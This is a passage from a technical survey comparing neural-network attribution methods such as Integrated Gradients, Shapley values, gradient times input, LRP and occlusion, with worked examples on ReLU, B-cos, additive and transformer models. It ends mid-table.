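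More functions give equal attributions when the baseline and input are fixed. In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) rescale the features so that the baseline becomes $(0,\dots,0)$ and the input $(1,\dots,1)$. They prove that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree if the rescaled model is a product of the same function of each feature, or a sum of such products. The features in each product are interchangeable, so both methods divide its change equally among them. For $e^{x_1}e^{x_2}$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, both methods give each feature about 3.19. At $(2,1)$, the features are no longer interchangeable after rescaling, and Integrated Gradients gives 12.72 and 6.36, while the Shapley values are 11.88 and 7.21. Hama and colleagues acknowledge that the interactions covered by their result are "still quite special".

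### The two running examples

Removing the biases from a ReLU network makes gradient times input, epsilon-LRP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agree from a zero baseline, but it doesn't bring the Shapley value into line. For the unbiased running example, $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at $(2,1)$, the outputs at the four corners are

$$v(\emptyset)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=2,\quad v(\{2\})=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1)=0,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

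If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 2 and $x_2$ then takes away 1. If $x_2$ comes first, it has no effect because the unit stays off, and $x_1$ then adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. Occlusion measures only the effect of each input when it comes last, which gives $(1,-1)$. The biased example $f_b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-0.2)$ works the same way.

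| Method, zero baseline | $f$, output 1 | $f_b$, output 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, epsilon-LRP | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale | 2, −1 | 1.6, −0.8 |
| Baseline Shapley value | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.3, −0.5 |
| Occlusion | 1, −1 | 0.8, −1 |

The diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$ never crosses the kink in $f$ at $x_1=x_2$, but the corner $(0,1)$ of the rectangle between these points is on the other side of it. With the baseline $(1,0)$, $x_1-x_2$ is never negative in the rectangle, so $f$ is linear there. Gradient times difference, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, the Shapley value and occlusion all give $(1,-1)$.

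For any ReLU network, these five methods agree if every unit has the same state at all corners, because the whole box then lies in one linear region. Checking every corner directly would take $2^n$ forward passes, whereas comparing Integrated Gradients with gradient times difference took only two. Units in the first layer are easier to check. A first-layer unit's pre-activation is largest when each feature takes whichever of its two values contributes more, and smallest when each takes the other value. If these two extremes have the same sign, the unit stays in the same state throughout the box.

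### The maximum of two features

The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ occurs in max pooling, and Feng and colleagues use it as their example of an interaction that arises naturally in ReLU networks. With a zero baseline, each point on the straight line is $(tx_1,tx_2)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. Whichever feature is larger at the input is larger all along the line, so its derivative is 1 and the other's is 0. Integrated Gradients therefore gives

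$$\mathrm{IG}_1=\begin{cases}x_1 & x_1>x_2\\ 0 & x_1<x_2.\end{cases}$$

Feng and colleagues give a different condition, that $x_1$ receives its own value whenever $x_1+x_2>0$. This looks wrong, because at $(1,3)$ the first feature would receive 1 and the second, by symmetry, 3. These sum to 4, but the maximum is 3. The printed formula would be correct for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$.

The Shapley value of the first feature is

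$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_1,x_2)-\max(0,x_2)\bigr].$$

How far this is from Integrated Gradients depends on the signs of the features.

| Input | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley value | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 |
| (3, −1) | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| (−1, −3) | −1, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, −1 |

At $(3,1)$ the smaller feature gets Shapley credit because it would have raised the maximum to 1 on its own. When the signs differ, the positive feature is the maximum throughout the rectangle, so the function is linear there and all three methods agree. When both features are negative, replacing either one with zero raises the maximum to zero, so the Shapley value splits the negative output equally between them.

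At $(1,1)$, where Integrated Gradients is undefined, the Shapley value gives each feature one half, the same split as Haimanko's extension.

By Sundararajan and Najmi's own definition, the Shapley values for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(5,1)$ with a zero baseline are both 0.5, because the minimum stays at zero until both features take their actual values. They instead report 2.5 and −1.5. Those numbers result from leaving an absent feature out of the minimum instead of setting it to zero, so that $x_1$ alone gives 5 and $x_2$ alone gives 1. That would also explain their comment that $x_1$ tries to increase the minimum and $x_2$ to decrease it.

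### When three methods agree at every input

Integrated Gradients equals the Shapley value when the model is multilinear, and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline equals gradient times input when the model is homogeneous of degree 1. For two features, we can find every function on which all three attributions agree at every input.

If gradient times input equals the zero-baseline Shapley value, then it is complete, because the Shapley value is complete. By the converse proved in the previous section, $f-f(0)$ is then homogeneous of degree 1, so gradient times input also equals Integrated Gradients.

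Adding a constant to $f$ changes no attribution, so let $f(0,0)=0$, and consider inputs with both features positive. By homogeneity, $f$ is linear along each axis, with $f(x_1,0)=ax_1$ and $f(0,x_2)=bx_2$ for some constants $a$ and $b$. The requirement for the first feature is

$$x_1\,\partial_1 f=\tfrac12\bigl[ax_1+f(x_1,x_2)-bx_2\bigr].$$

Write $f=ax_1+bx_2+g$, where $g$ is the interaction between the features. The linear terms cancel, leaving

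$$x_1\,\partial_1 g=\tfrac12\,g,\qquad\text{and likewise}\qquad x_2\,\partial_2 g=\tfrac12\,g.$$

The first equation makes the derivative of $g/\sqrt{x_1}$ with respect to $x_1$ zero, so $g$ is $\sqrt{x_1}$ times a function of $x_2$. The second equation makes that function a multiple of $\sqrt{x_2}$. The same argument works in the other quadrants with absolute values, so in each quadrant

$$f(x_1,x_2)=f(0,0)+ax_1+bx_2+C\sqrt{|x_1x_2|}.$$

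The constant $C$ can differ between quadrants, and $a$ and $b$ can differ between the positive and negative halves of their axes.

Conversely, all three methods agree on every function of this form. The root term is homogeneous of degree 1 and zero on both axes, and each method divides it equally. For $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$ at $(4,9)$, the output is 6 and each feature gets 3. So the three methods can agree at every input even though the features interact. Occlusion instead gives 6 to each feature, because setting either one to zero removes the entire output.

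No ReLU network can compute the root term. If $x_2$ stays at 1, the term becomes $C\sqrt{x_1}$, which is a curve, while a ReLU network's output consists of finitely many straight pieces along any line. Hence $C=0$ in every quadrant, and the network computes

$$f(x_1,x_2)=f(0,0)+g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2),$$

where each $g_i$ bends only at zero. This is the same class of functions that the corrected version of Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 4 produced, and occlusion agrees on it too.

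The same conclusion holds with more features. The argument applies first to inputs with two nonzero features, then to inputs with three, and so on. In each orthant, it allows one extra term for every group of $k$ features, a multiple of the $k$th root of the absolute value of their product. None of these terms is piecewise linear when $k$ is at least 2. So if gradient times input equals the zero-baseline Shapley value at every input of a ReLU network, the network is additive.

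### Agreement along a line

At particular inputs, a ReLU network with an interaction can still pass. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-0.5)$ at $(2,1)$ with a zero baseline. The unit is on for the second half of the straight line, so Integrated Gradients gives half of $(2,-1)$, which is $(1,-0.5)$. For the Shapley value, the output is 1.5 with $x_1$ alone, 0 with $x_2$ alone and 0.5 with both, so the values are

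$$\tfrac12(1.5+0.5)=1,\qquad \tfrac12\bigl(0+(0.5-1.5)\bigr)=-0.5 .$$

The exact match does not hold at $(3,1)$. The unit is now on for the last three quarters of the line, so Integrated Gradients gives $(2.25,-0.75)$, while the Shapley values are $(2,-0.5)$.

When $x_2$ is positive and the unit is on at the input, the Shapley value of $x_2$ is $-x_2/2$, because $x_2$ has no effect if it is added first and lowers the output by $x_2$ if it is added second. Integrated Gradients gives $-x_2$ times the fraction of the line on which the unit is on, which is one half only when $x_1-x_2=1$. A test on $(2,1)$, $(5,4)$ and $(10,9)$ would therefore show perfect agreement, although the two methods differ at every input of this kind where $x_1-x_2\neq 1$. Gradient times input disagrees with both at all three test points. At $(2,1)$, for example, it gives $(2,-1)$.

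## Measured gaps in image, text and tabular networks

The equalities above are exact, but few trained networks satisfy their conditions, because ordinary networks have biases and their features interact. Measured gaps range from almost nothing on a shallow text classifier to nearly 100% on large image classifiers, though the figures depend heavily on how each paper defines a gap.

### Image classifiers with and without biases

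Hesse and colleagues tested the homogeneity condition on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, each with and without biases. On the validation images, they then compared gradient times input with Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline, using 128 gradients per image to approximate Integrated Gradients.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Gap, with biases | Gap, without |
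|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The gap is the average, over all features and images, of

$$\frac{\bigl|\mathrm{IG}_i-x_i\,\partial_i f(x)\bigr|}{|\mathrm{IG}_i|}.$$

For the biased running example $f_b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-0.2)$ at $(2,1)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(1.6,-0.8)$ and gradient times input gives $(2,-1)$. The gap is 25%. For a single ReLU to produce a gap as large as VGG16's, it would have to stay off for 49% of the path.

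Attributing zero to every pixel would score exactly 100% on this measure, and gradient times input on VGG16 was barely closer to Integrated Gradients than that. But doubling the Integrated Gradients attributions at every pixel would also score 100%, although the heatmap would look identical. The measure also weights every feature equally, however small its attribution. A background value with attributions of 0.0001 and 0.0003 contributes a 200% difference to the average, though nobody would notice it in the heatmap.

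So the two methods give different numbers on ordinary image networks, but these figures don't measure how different the heatmaps look or whether the same pixels rank highest. Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between the two methods on tabular data, which is consistent with these figures because their metrics compared top features, order and signs.

The small gaps that remain without biases seem more likely to come from rounding than from the numerical approximation of the integral, which is the explanation Hesse and colleagues give. On a homogeneous network, the gradient is the same everywhere on the path except at zero, so averaging it along the path should give the right answer. Rounding could still produce visible gaps because the metric magnifies tiny errors wherever Integrated Gradients is close to zero.

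"Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks" describes the loss of accuracy from removing biases as marginal, which is fair for VGG16. For ResNet-50, however, top-5 errors rose from 7.44% to 8.88% of images, an increase of about a fifth. The paper suggests that a network without biases may learn some kind of averaging to compensate, but it doesn't test this.

The ResNet-50 in the experiment is also a variant that trains without batch normalization. Most networks of this family contain batch normalization layers, which add biases of their own, so the experiment covers no network with them. Removing the biases makes the methods agree, but on a different network. An existing classifier with biases still gets two different attributions.

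Hesse and colleagues scored attributions on AlexNet by blurring pixels in order of importance and tracking the network's output or accuracy. On the version without biases, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had nearly identical scores on all four tests, as the theorem predicts. Their table omits gradient times input on the ordinary AlexNet, so it doesn't show whether the 79% gap makes gradient times input a worse explanation.

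Removing biases also hardly changed average performance on tabular data. The researchers tested this by training small networks to predict ten-year survival from 118 medical attributes, using 200 random training sets of 100 people each. Removing biases did make it faster to train with a penalty on attributions. With a ResNet-50, averaging over 32 baselines took about 130 times as long per step as computing a single gradient on the bias-free network.

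### How much the biases contribute

On a ReLU network, gradient times input sums to the output minus the biases' contribution. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call the input and bias terms together the full gradient. They count every constant in the network as a bias, including those inside batch normalization layers, and report that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

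Batch normalization rescales each unit during training, using the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. At test time it uses stored values $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ instead, together with two learned parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The layer then computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta
=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,z+\left(\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\right),$$

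where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The factor in front of $z$ acts as a weight, and the bracket is a bias. A ReLU network with batch normalization therefore still satisfies the equality between gradient times input and epsilon-LRP, provided the LRP program counts the bracket in its denominators. But it is not homogeneous, even if a programmer has switched off every bias parameter in its linear layers.

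Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, set all the biases of more than 20 published ImageNet classifiers to zero, including those in batch normalization. Only the six networks without batch normalization, among them AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, still worked, and nearly all of these lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The change in their outputs was almost entirely a scaling by a common factor below 1, which lowers the network's confidence without changing the class it predicts.

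For one photograph of a gazelle, the "gazelle" score in an ordinary ResNet-50 was 18.3. Grabska-Barwińska multiplied each hidden activation by the derivative of the score with respect to that activation, then summed the products within each layer. In a network without biases, this sum equals the score at every layer. In the ordinary ResNet-50, it was negative at many layers, so the biases above those layers must have contributed more than the entire score for this image.

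Retraining can remove this dependence. Grabska-Barwińska gradually shrank the biases of VGG16 and ResNet-50 to zero while training each network to match its original outputs. VGG16 recovered all of its original performance and ResNet-50 more than 99%. This ResNet-50 included batch normalization, with the scaling kept and the constants removed, so the result partly fills the gap in the experiment of Hesse and colleagues. After retraining, the sum for the gazelle was 20.2 at every layer, equal to the new score.

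Setting VGG16's biases to zero hardly changed its maps of activation times gradient, whose correlation with the originals stayed above 0.95 at every layer. Yet Hesse and colleagues found a gap of almost 98% between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the same architecture. The results differ partly because a correlation mostly reflects the large attributions, while an average relative difference gives the small ones equal weight. The path of Integrated Gradients also matters. The inputs to Hesse and colleagues' networks are pixel values relative to the average colour, so the zero baseline is a uniform grey, and half the path consists of images with less than half the original contrast. Cutting the contrast to a tenth makes a first-layer bias ten times as large relative to the signal, so biases that barely matter at full contrast can dominate near the baseline.

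Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, observe that biases contribute non-negligibly to correct predictions. Hesse and colleagues find this somewhat contradictory to their own results. The retraining experiments suggest that the two findings are compatible, because networks use biases when they have them but can also be trained to work without them. *Mad Max* (2018) reports that a convolutional network trained without biases or batch normalization classified handwritten digits competitively, but that keeping the bias term was crucial when batch normalization was used.

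Grabska-Barwińska tested whether eliminating the bias contribution improves attribution maps. The test removed the least important pixels until the predicted class changed, and compared the result with that from heatmaps borrowed from other images. Eliminating the biases improved signed maps from most hidden layers of ResNet-50, but not maps at the input or the best maps, which came from the top two layers. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that completeness is not essential for interpretability, which fits the evidence from these two networks.

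*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) computes gradient times input for every class on ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, and adds a separate column for the biases so that each row sums exactly to a logit. When an attacker altered an image slightly to fool the network, this matrix typically changed at least twice as much as the logits. Most of the changes in individual attributions cancelled in the sums. A small change in the output therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in gradient times input, even when the bias column makes the total exact.

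### How close to linear: the Sensitivity-n curves

No attribution method can satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ on a network with interactions, but Ancona and colleagues measured how close methods come. For each of 1,000 examples per dataset, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and computed the correlation between the sets' summed attributions and the drops in output from setting those features to zero. They repeated this for values of $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features.

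A small classifier of film reviews was the closest to linear. It represented each word by 32 numbers and had one hidden layer of 250 ReLUs. The curves of all the methods nearly coincided on this network, with a correlation close to 1 for almost every $n$. Ancona and colleagues conclude that the network had become almost linear, with each word contributing independently of its context.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test supports a slightly weaker one. By the corrected version of the paper's Proposition 4, even a perfect score would prove only that the network is additive. The paper sums the attributions over each word's 32 numbers before testing them, so interactions within a word don't lower the score. A correlation also doesn't change when all the attributions double, so methods with identical curves could still differ by a constant factor.

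Results on the same reviews were very different for an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the words in order. It uses gates, which are units whose outputs multiply those of other units. The LSTM and the shallow network were both 87.3% accurate, so accuracy is a poor guide to how linear a model is. DeepLIFT had closely matched Integrated Gradients on the other networks but failed on the LSTM. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does not cover multiplication, and the version that Ancona and colleagues tested uses ordinary derivatives for that operation.

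Their example of the problem is

$$h(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

At $(3,2)$ with a zero baseline, both factors equal 2 and the output is 4. DeepLIFT's slope for the first ReLU is $(2-0)/(2-(-1))=2/3$, and the derivative of the product with respect to that factor is 2, so $x_1$ receives $3\times\tfrac23\times2=4$. By the same calculation, $x_2$ receives $2\times1\times2=4$. The total is 8, twice the output. Integrated Gradients gives $8/3$ to $x_1$ and $4/3$ to $x_2$, which sum to the output of 4.

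On image networks, the curves separated more as the networks became more complex. Ancona and colleagues tested small digit classifiers, a convolutional network with 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small colour photographs), and Inception V3, a much larger classifier with 95.9% accuracy on their 1,000 test photographs. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT stayed close to each other on the networks without gates. But on Inception V3, none of the gradient-based methods predicted well even whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output.

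Occlusion's correlation is perfect at $n=1$ by definition, but it fell steadily as $n$ grew in every experiment. In a test on a sigmoid network for digits, pixels were removed one at a time in the order each method ranked them. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output more at first, but after about 20 removals the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. The likely reason is redundancy. When several white pixels carry the same evidence, removing any one changes the output little, so occlusion gives each a low score, even though removing all of them would change the output a lot.

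These curves date from 2017 and 2018, and Inception V3 is small by current standards. The test behind them also sets random pixels to mid-grey, which produces speckled images unlike anything in the training data. A low correlation may partly reflect the network's erratic behaviour on such images. Still, there is no reason to expect larger networks with more interactions to be closer to linear.

### How close to additive: networks fitted to known functions

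On a real dataset nobody knows whether the true relationship is additive. Feng and colleagues got around this by simulating data from a known function:

$$\max(0,x_1)+x_2^3+e^{-2x_3}+\frac{1}{1+|x_4|}+\sqrt{|x_5|}.$$

One experiment used 10,000 samples with each feature uniform between −1 and 2, added noise with variance 0.25, and fitted ReLU networks with settings chosen by cross-validation. It then compared Integrated Gradients with the baseline Shapley value at 100 random points, using a baseline of 0.5 for every feature. The two methods agree on additive models, so any difference must come from interactions that the fitted network contains but the data-generating function does not.

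All five features showed differences, which were similar in size for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, smaller for $x_5$ and much smaller for $x_4$, whose term also varies least (from one third to 1). So a ReLU network trained on additive data is only roughly additive. Feng and colleagues judge the differences not to be substantial. They base this on histograms of the raw differences, which they don't compare with the size of the attributions, so it is hard to say whether the differences are 1% or 10% of the attributions.

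A second simulation used a function with interactions, in which eight linear terms accompany

$$x_1x_2+0.5\,x_3x_4^2+2\max(x_5,x_6)+1.5\,|x_7+x_8|.$$

The product $x_1x_2$ is multilinear, so the methods agree about $x_1$ and $x_2$ on the true function. They disagreed on the fitted network, where some disagreement is unavoidable because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and can only approximate a product. For the other features, the methods already disagree on the true function, and Feng and colleagues found that fitting a network did not make these differences substantially larger.

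The paper's formulas give a sense of scale. For $x_3$, the Shapley value minus Integrated Gradients on the true function is

$$\frac{0.5}{6}\,(x_3-0.5)(x_4-0.5)^2,$$

which is at most 0.28 in absolute value within the range of the data. At $(x_3,x_4)=(2,2)$, where the difference is largest, the interaction term contributes 1.59 to the Shapley value of $x_3$ and 1.31 to its Integrated Gradients. Someone reading either number would draw much the same conclusion about $x_3$. The simulations cover only up to eight independent features and smooth or gently bent functions, however, so they say nothing about images.

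### Dividing the inputs into regions

A model with strong interactions overall may have hardly any within part of its input space. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, use this to make methods agree on a model that nobody has changed. In their simplest example, leaving out two features that the model ignores,

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\begin{cases}x_1 & x_2\ge0\\ x_3 & x_2<0,\end{cases}$$

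with independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. Absent features are averaged over the data, as in marginal SHAP. The methods they compare differ in when they switch a feature on. Partial dependence switches it on first, before any other feature. Permutation importance, in the form they use, switches it on last. SHAP averages over all orders.

At the input $(0.8,0.5,-0.4)$ the output is 0.8, and the average output is 0.

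| Effect of switching the feature on | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Averaged over all orders (SHAP) | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Last | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Any of these, using only data with $x_2\ge0$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The model equals $x_1$ where $x_2\ge0$, so it has no interactions there and the methods agree. Laberge and colleagues find such regions automatically by growing a decision tree. At each step, the tree tries splits on the features that interact most and keeps the one that leaves the model closest to additive on both sides. In this example, it split at $x_2=0.02$. They report that the procedure also increased agreement for random forests and boosted trees on six real datasets.

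*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to dependent features and includes a neural network. The data are hourly bicycle rentals in Washington in 2011 and 2012, with ten features for time and weather. The table gives the disagreement with regions as a percentage of the disagreement without them, measured on test data and averaged over five runs. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight regions.

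| What the two methods do differently | Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a feature on first or last | Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| | Boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| | Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Average over marginal or conditional data | Neural network | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| | Boosted trees | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| | Random forest | 37% | 18% | 16% |

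Very few splits produced these large reductions. One important split was on whether the day was a working day, because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The neural network behaved much like the tree models, so its interactions apparently reflected the data more than its architecture.

Herbinger and colleagues don't include gradient methods in their comparison, but the reasoning extends to them. The regions of a decision tree are boxes. If the baseline and the input lie in the same box, the box also contains the straight line between them and every point that takes some features from one and the rest from the other. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the baseline Shapley value therefore give the same result for a neural network that is additive within the box.

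The approach works best when effects change abruptly, as in the example above, where one split removes the interaction completely. For a product $x_1x_2$ of independent features, the effect of switching $x_1$ on first differs from the effect of switching it on last by $(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means within the region. Halving the range of $x_2$ only halves this difference, so no finite number of regions eliminates it. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth effects may require too many regions for the result to be readable.

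Regional attributions also explain the deviation from the average within the region, rather than the average over all the data. In the example, $x_2$ gets zero in both regions, although it decides whether the model uses $x_1$ or $x_3$. Its influence is in the definition of the regions, so a user who sees only the numbers $(0.8,0,0)$ would miss it.

Another way to reduce disagreement is to merge features instead of dividing the data. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad treat groups such as patches of pixels as single features, and prove that only interactions between groups cause the methods to disagree. For $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$ with a zero baseline, every method that measures changes in output attributes 6 to a group containing both features, but the attribution no longer distinguishes $x_1$ from $x_2$. Putting all features in one group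 guarantees agreement, but that agreement is worthless because the attribution no longer distinguishes any features.

The example also raises a concern separate from disagreement between methods, because SHAP gives $x_3$ an attribution of −0.1 at an input where changing $x_3$ has no effect. Amoukou and Brunel (2025) argue in *Regional Explanations* that local Shapley values can't reliably detect which features matter locally, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. If they are right, making another method agree with SHAP on the whole dataset would do little to ensure that it detects locally important features.

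### Networks built to satisfy a condition

Developers can also make attribution easier by choosing an architecture that imposes the conditions under which attributions coincide, such as a bias-free network, a B-cos network or a neural additive model. Training can move other networks towards those conditions because, according to Laberge and colleagues, networks trained with a reward for agreement between explainers tend to become more linear.

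B-cos networks replace the usual weighted sum by

$$|\cos(a,w)|^{B-1}\;w\cdot a,$$

where $a$ is the vector of inputs to the unit, $w$ is a weight vector of length 1, and $B$ is a number above 1, often 2. The cosine is 1 when $a$ points in the direction of $w$ and 0 when the two are perpendicular, so the unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. For a given input, each cosine is just a number, and the whole network reduces to a matrix $W(x)$ times the input. The attribution of feature $i$ for one class is its entry in that class's row of $W(x)$, multiplied by $x_i$. These attributions sum exactly to the output. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, who introduced the design in *B-cos Networks* (2022), report accuracy on ImageNet similar to that of conventional networks.

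This attribution differs from gradient times input because $W(x)$ changes when the input moves slightly, whereas the matrix of a bias-free ReLU network stays constant, which makes the two attributions equal there. For example, a single unit with $B=2$ and $w=(1,0)$ at the input $(3,4)$ has a cosine of $3/5$ and an output of $0.6\times3=1.8$.

| Method, zero baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
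| B-cos attribution, $W(x)$ times input | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.80 |
| Baseline Shapley value | 2.40 | −0.60 | 1.80 |
| Occlusion | 1.80 | −1.20 | 0.60 |

Stretching the input doesn't change the cosine, so the unit is positively homogeneous of degree 1, and gradient times input agrees with Integrated Gradients. A network made only of such layers has the same property. Both methods give $x_2$ a negative attribution because increasing it turns the input away from $w$ and lowers the cosine. The B-cos attribution misses this effect because it treats the cosine as a constant, even though setting $x_2$ to zero would raise the output from 1.8 to 3. Gradient times input reproduces the B-cos attribution only if the backward pass also treats the cosine as a constant. The architecture therefore provides a complete attribution with little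 loss of accuracy, but that attribution need not agree with the standard ones.

Neural additive models (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2021) give each feature its own small network and add up the outputs. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale, occlusion and the baseline Shapley value therefore give the same attributions for the summed score, whichever baseline they share. There is little need for these methods, though, because one can plot each network's output against its feature.

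An additive model can't represent interactions. If the target is the XOR of two fair coin flips, the best additive model always predicts one half. For the bicycle data of Herbinger and colleagues, an additive model has a single curve for the hour of the day, and the working-day feature can only shift that curve up or down. The model therefore can't put the peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon at weekends.

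Gradient times input still differs from the other methods on a neural additive model whose small networks have biases. Removing the biases would make gradient times input match the other methods when they use a zero baseline, but each feature's curve would then be two straight lines meeting at zero. With the hour coded from 0 to 23, the model could only predict that rentals rise all day or fall all day.

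## Transformers: attention, normalization and gated units

Most current language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and represents each as a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, a small network of linear layers and activation functions. The attention block updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, and the MLP processes each token's vector separately. Skip connections add each block's output to the vector that entered it, and normalization steps keep the vectors at a standard size. The features are the entries of the embeddings, and a token's attribution is the sum of its entries' attributions.

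Biases, a major obstacle to agreement in image networks, matter less in transformers because many open-weight language models use linear layers without them, as Golden (2025) notes in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. The obstacles here are normalization, attention and gated activation functions, which all multiply or divide one input-dependent quantity by another.

### Normalization cancels the total

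RMSNorm, the usual normalization in recent language models, divides a vector $x$ by the root mean square of its entries. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, which is a linear step. In both, dividing the vector by its own length is the nonlinear step that complicates attribution.

Doubling $x$ doesn't change $x/|x|$, so the function is homogeneous of degree 0, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. By Euler's theorem, gradient times input then sums to zero. Take

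$$f(x)=\frac{w\cdot x}{|x|},\qquad w=(1,0),\quad x=(3,4).$$

The output is $3/5=0.6$. The derivatives are $1/5-9/125=0.128$ and $-12/125=-0.096$, so gradient times input is $(0.384,-0.384)$. If we instead treat the length 5 as a constant, the function is $x_1/5$ and the attributions are $(0.6,0)$. B-cos attributions hold the cosine constant in the same way.

| Method, zero baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
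|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, length held constant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.31 | −2.71 | 0.6 |
| Baseline Shapley value | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Occlusion | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The Integrated Gradients row assumes that the program adds $10^{-5}$ to the squared length. With $10^{-12}$ instead, the attributions become $(6.41,-5.81)$, although the output changes by less than a millionth. The slopes are inversely proportional to the distance from zero, so the part of the path closest to the baseline dominates the integral. A zero baseline is convenient for a bias-free ReLU network but a poor choice for a function that depends only on direction, because the zero vector has no direction.

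*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies Integrated Gradients to one block at a time and compares several baselines on the language model BERT. The block-by-block attributions best matched those for a whole layer when the attention baseline was the embedding of the token whose output was being explained.

For LayerNorm, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that gradient times input keeps only the fraction

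$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

of the total, where $\epsilon$ is the stabilizing constant. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, that is about one part in 100,000.

Skip connections complicate this, because they carry relevance around the blocks. Suppose that a transformer normalizes at the start of every block and once more before the output. Let $x_0$ be the embeddings, $b_l$ the vector that block $l$ adds, and $g_l$ the gradient of the output with respect to the running sum just after that addition. The last normalization makes the total for the finished sum zero. Each step down past a block subtracts $b_l\cdot g_l$ from the total, since the route through the block starts with a normalization and contributes nothing. At the embeddings, the total is

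$$x_0\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_0}=-\sum_l b_l\cdot g_l .$$

The embeddings therefore receive the negative of the blocks' total contribution. Consistent with this formula, Ali and colleagues found that the totals from gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the output of a transformer that classified handwritten digits.

### Products and gated units

If two quantities are each homogeneous of degree 1 in the input, their product has degree 2, so its gradient-times-input attributions sum to twice its value.

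The MLP blocks of Llama 3 contain such products. Their activation, SwiGLU, computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(u)\cdot v$, where $u$ and $v$ are different weighted sums of the same vector and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z\,\sigma(z)$. For the SiLU, epsilon-LRP uses the ratio $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)/z=\sigma(z)$ instead of the derivative. At $z=1$ the ratio is 0.731 and the derivative is 0.928. At $z=-2$ they have opposite signs, 0.119 and −0.091, because the SiLU is decreasing there. The ratio stays between 0 and 1, so epsilon-LRP doesn't blow up as it does on sigmoid and softplus units.

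Golden calls the SiLU homogeneous of order 1, which is true only if the sigmoid is held fixed at its current value. Otherwise, doubling the input can more than double the output, since $\mathrm{SiLU}(1) \approx 0.731$ and $\mathrm{SiLU}(2) \approx 1.762$.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) extends LRP to transformers with a rule that gives each factor of a product half the relevance, which corrects the double counting. The table applies this rule and three alternatives to $\mathrm{SiLU}(u)\cdot v$ at $u=1$, $v=2$, where the output is 1.462.

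| Treatment | $u$ | $v$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
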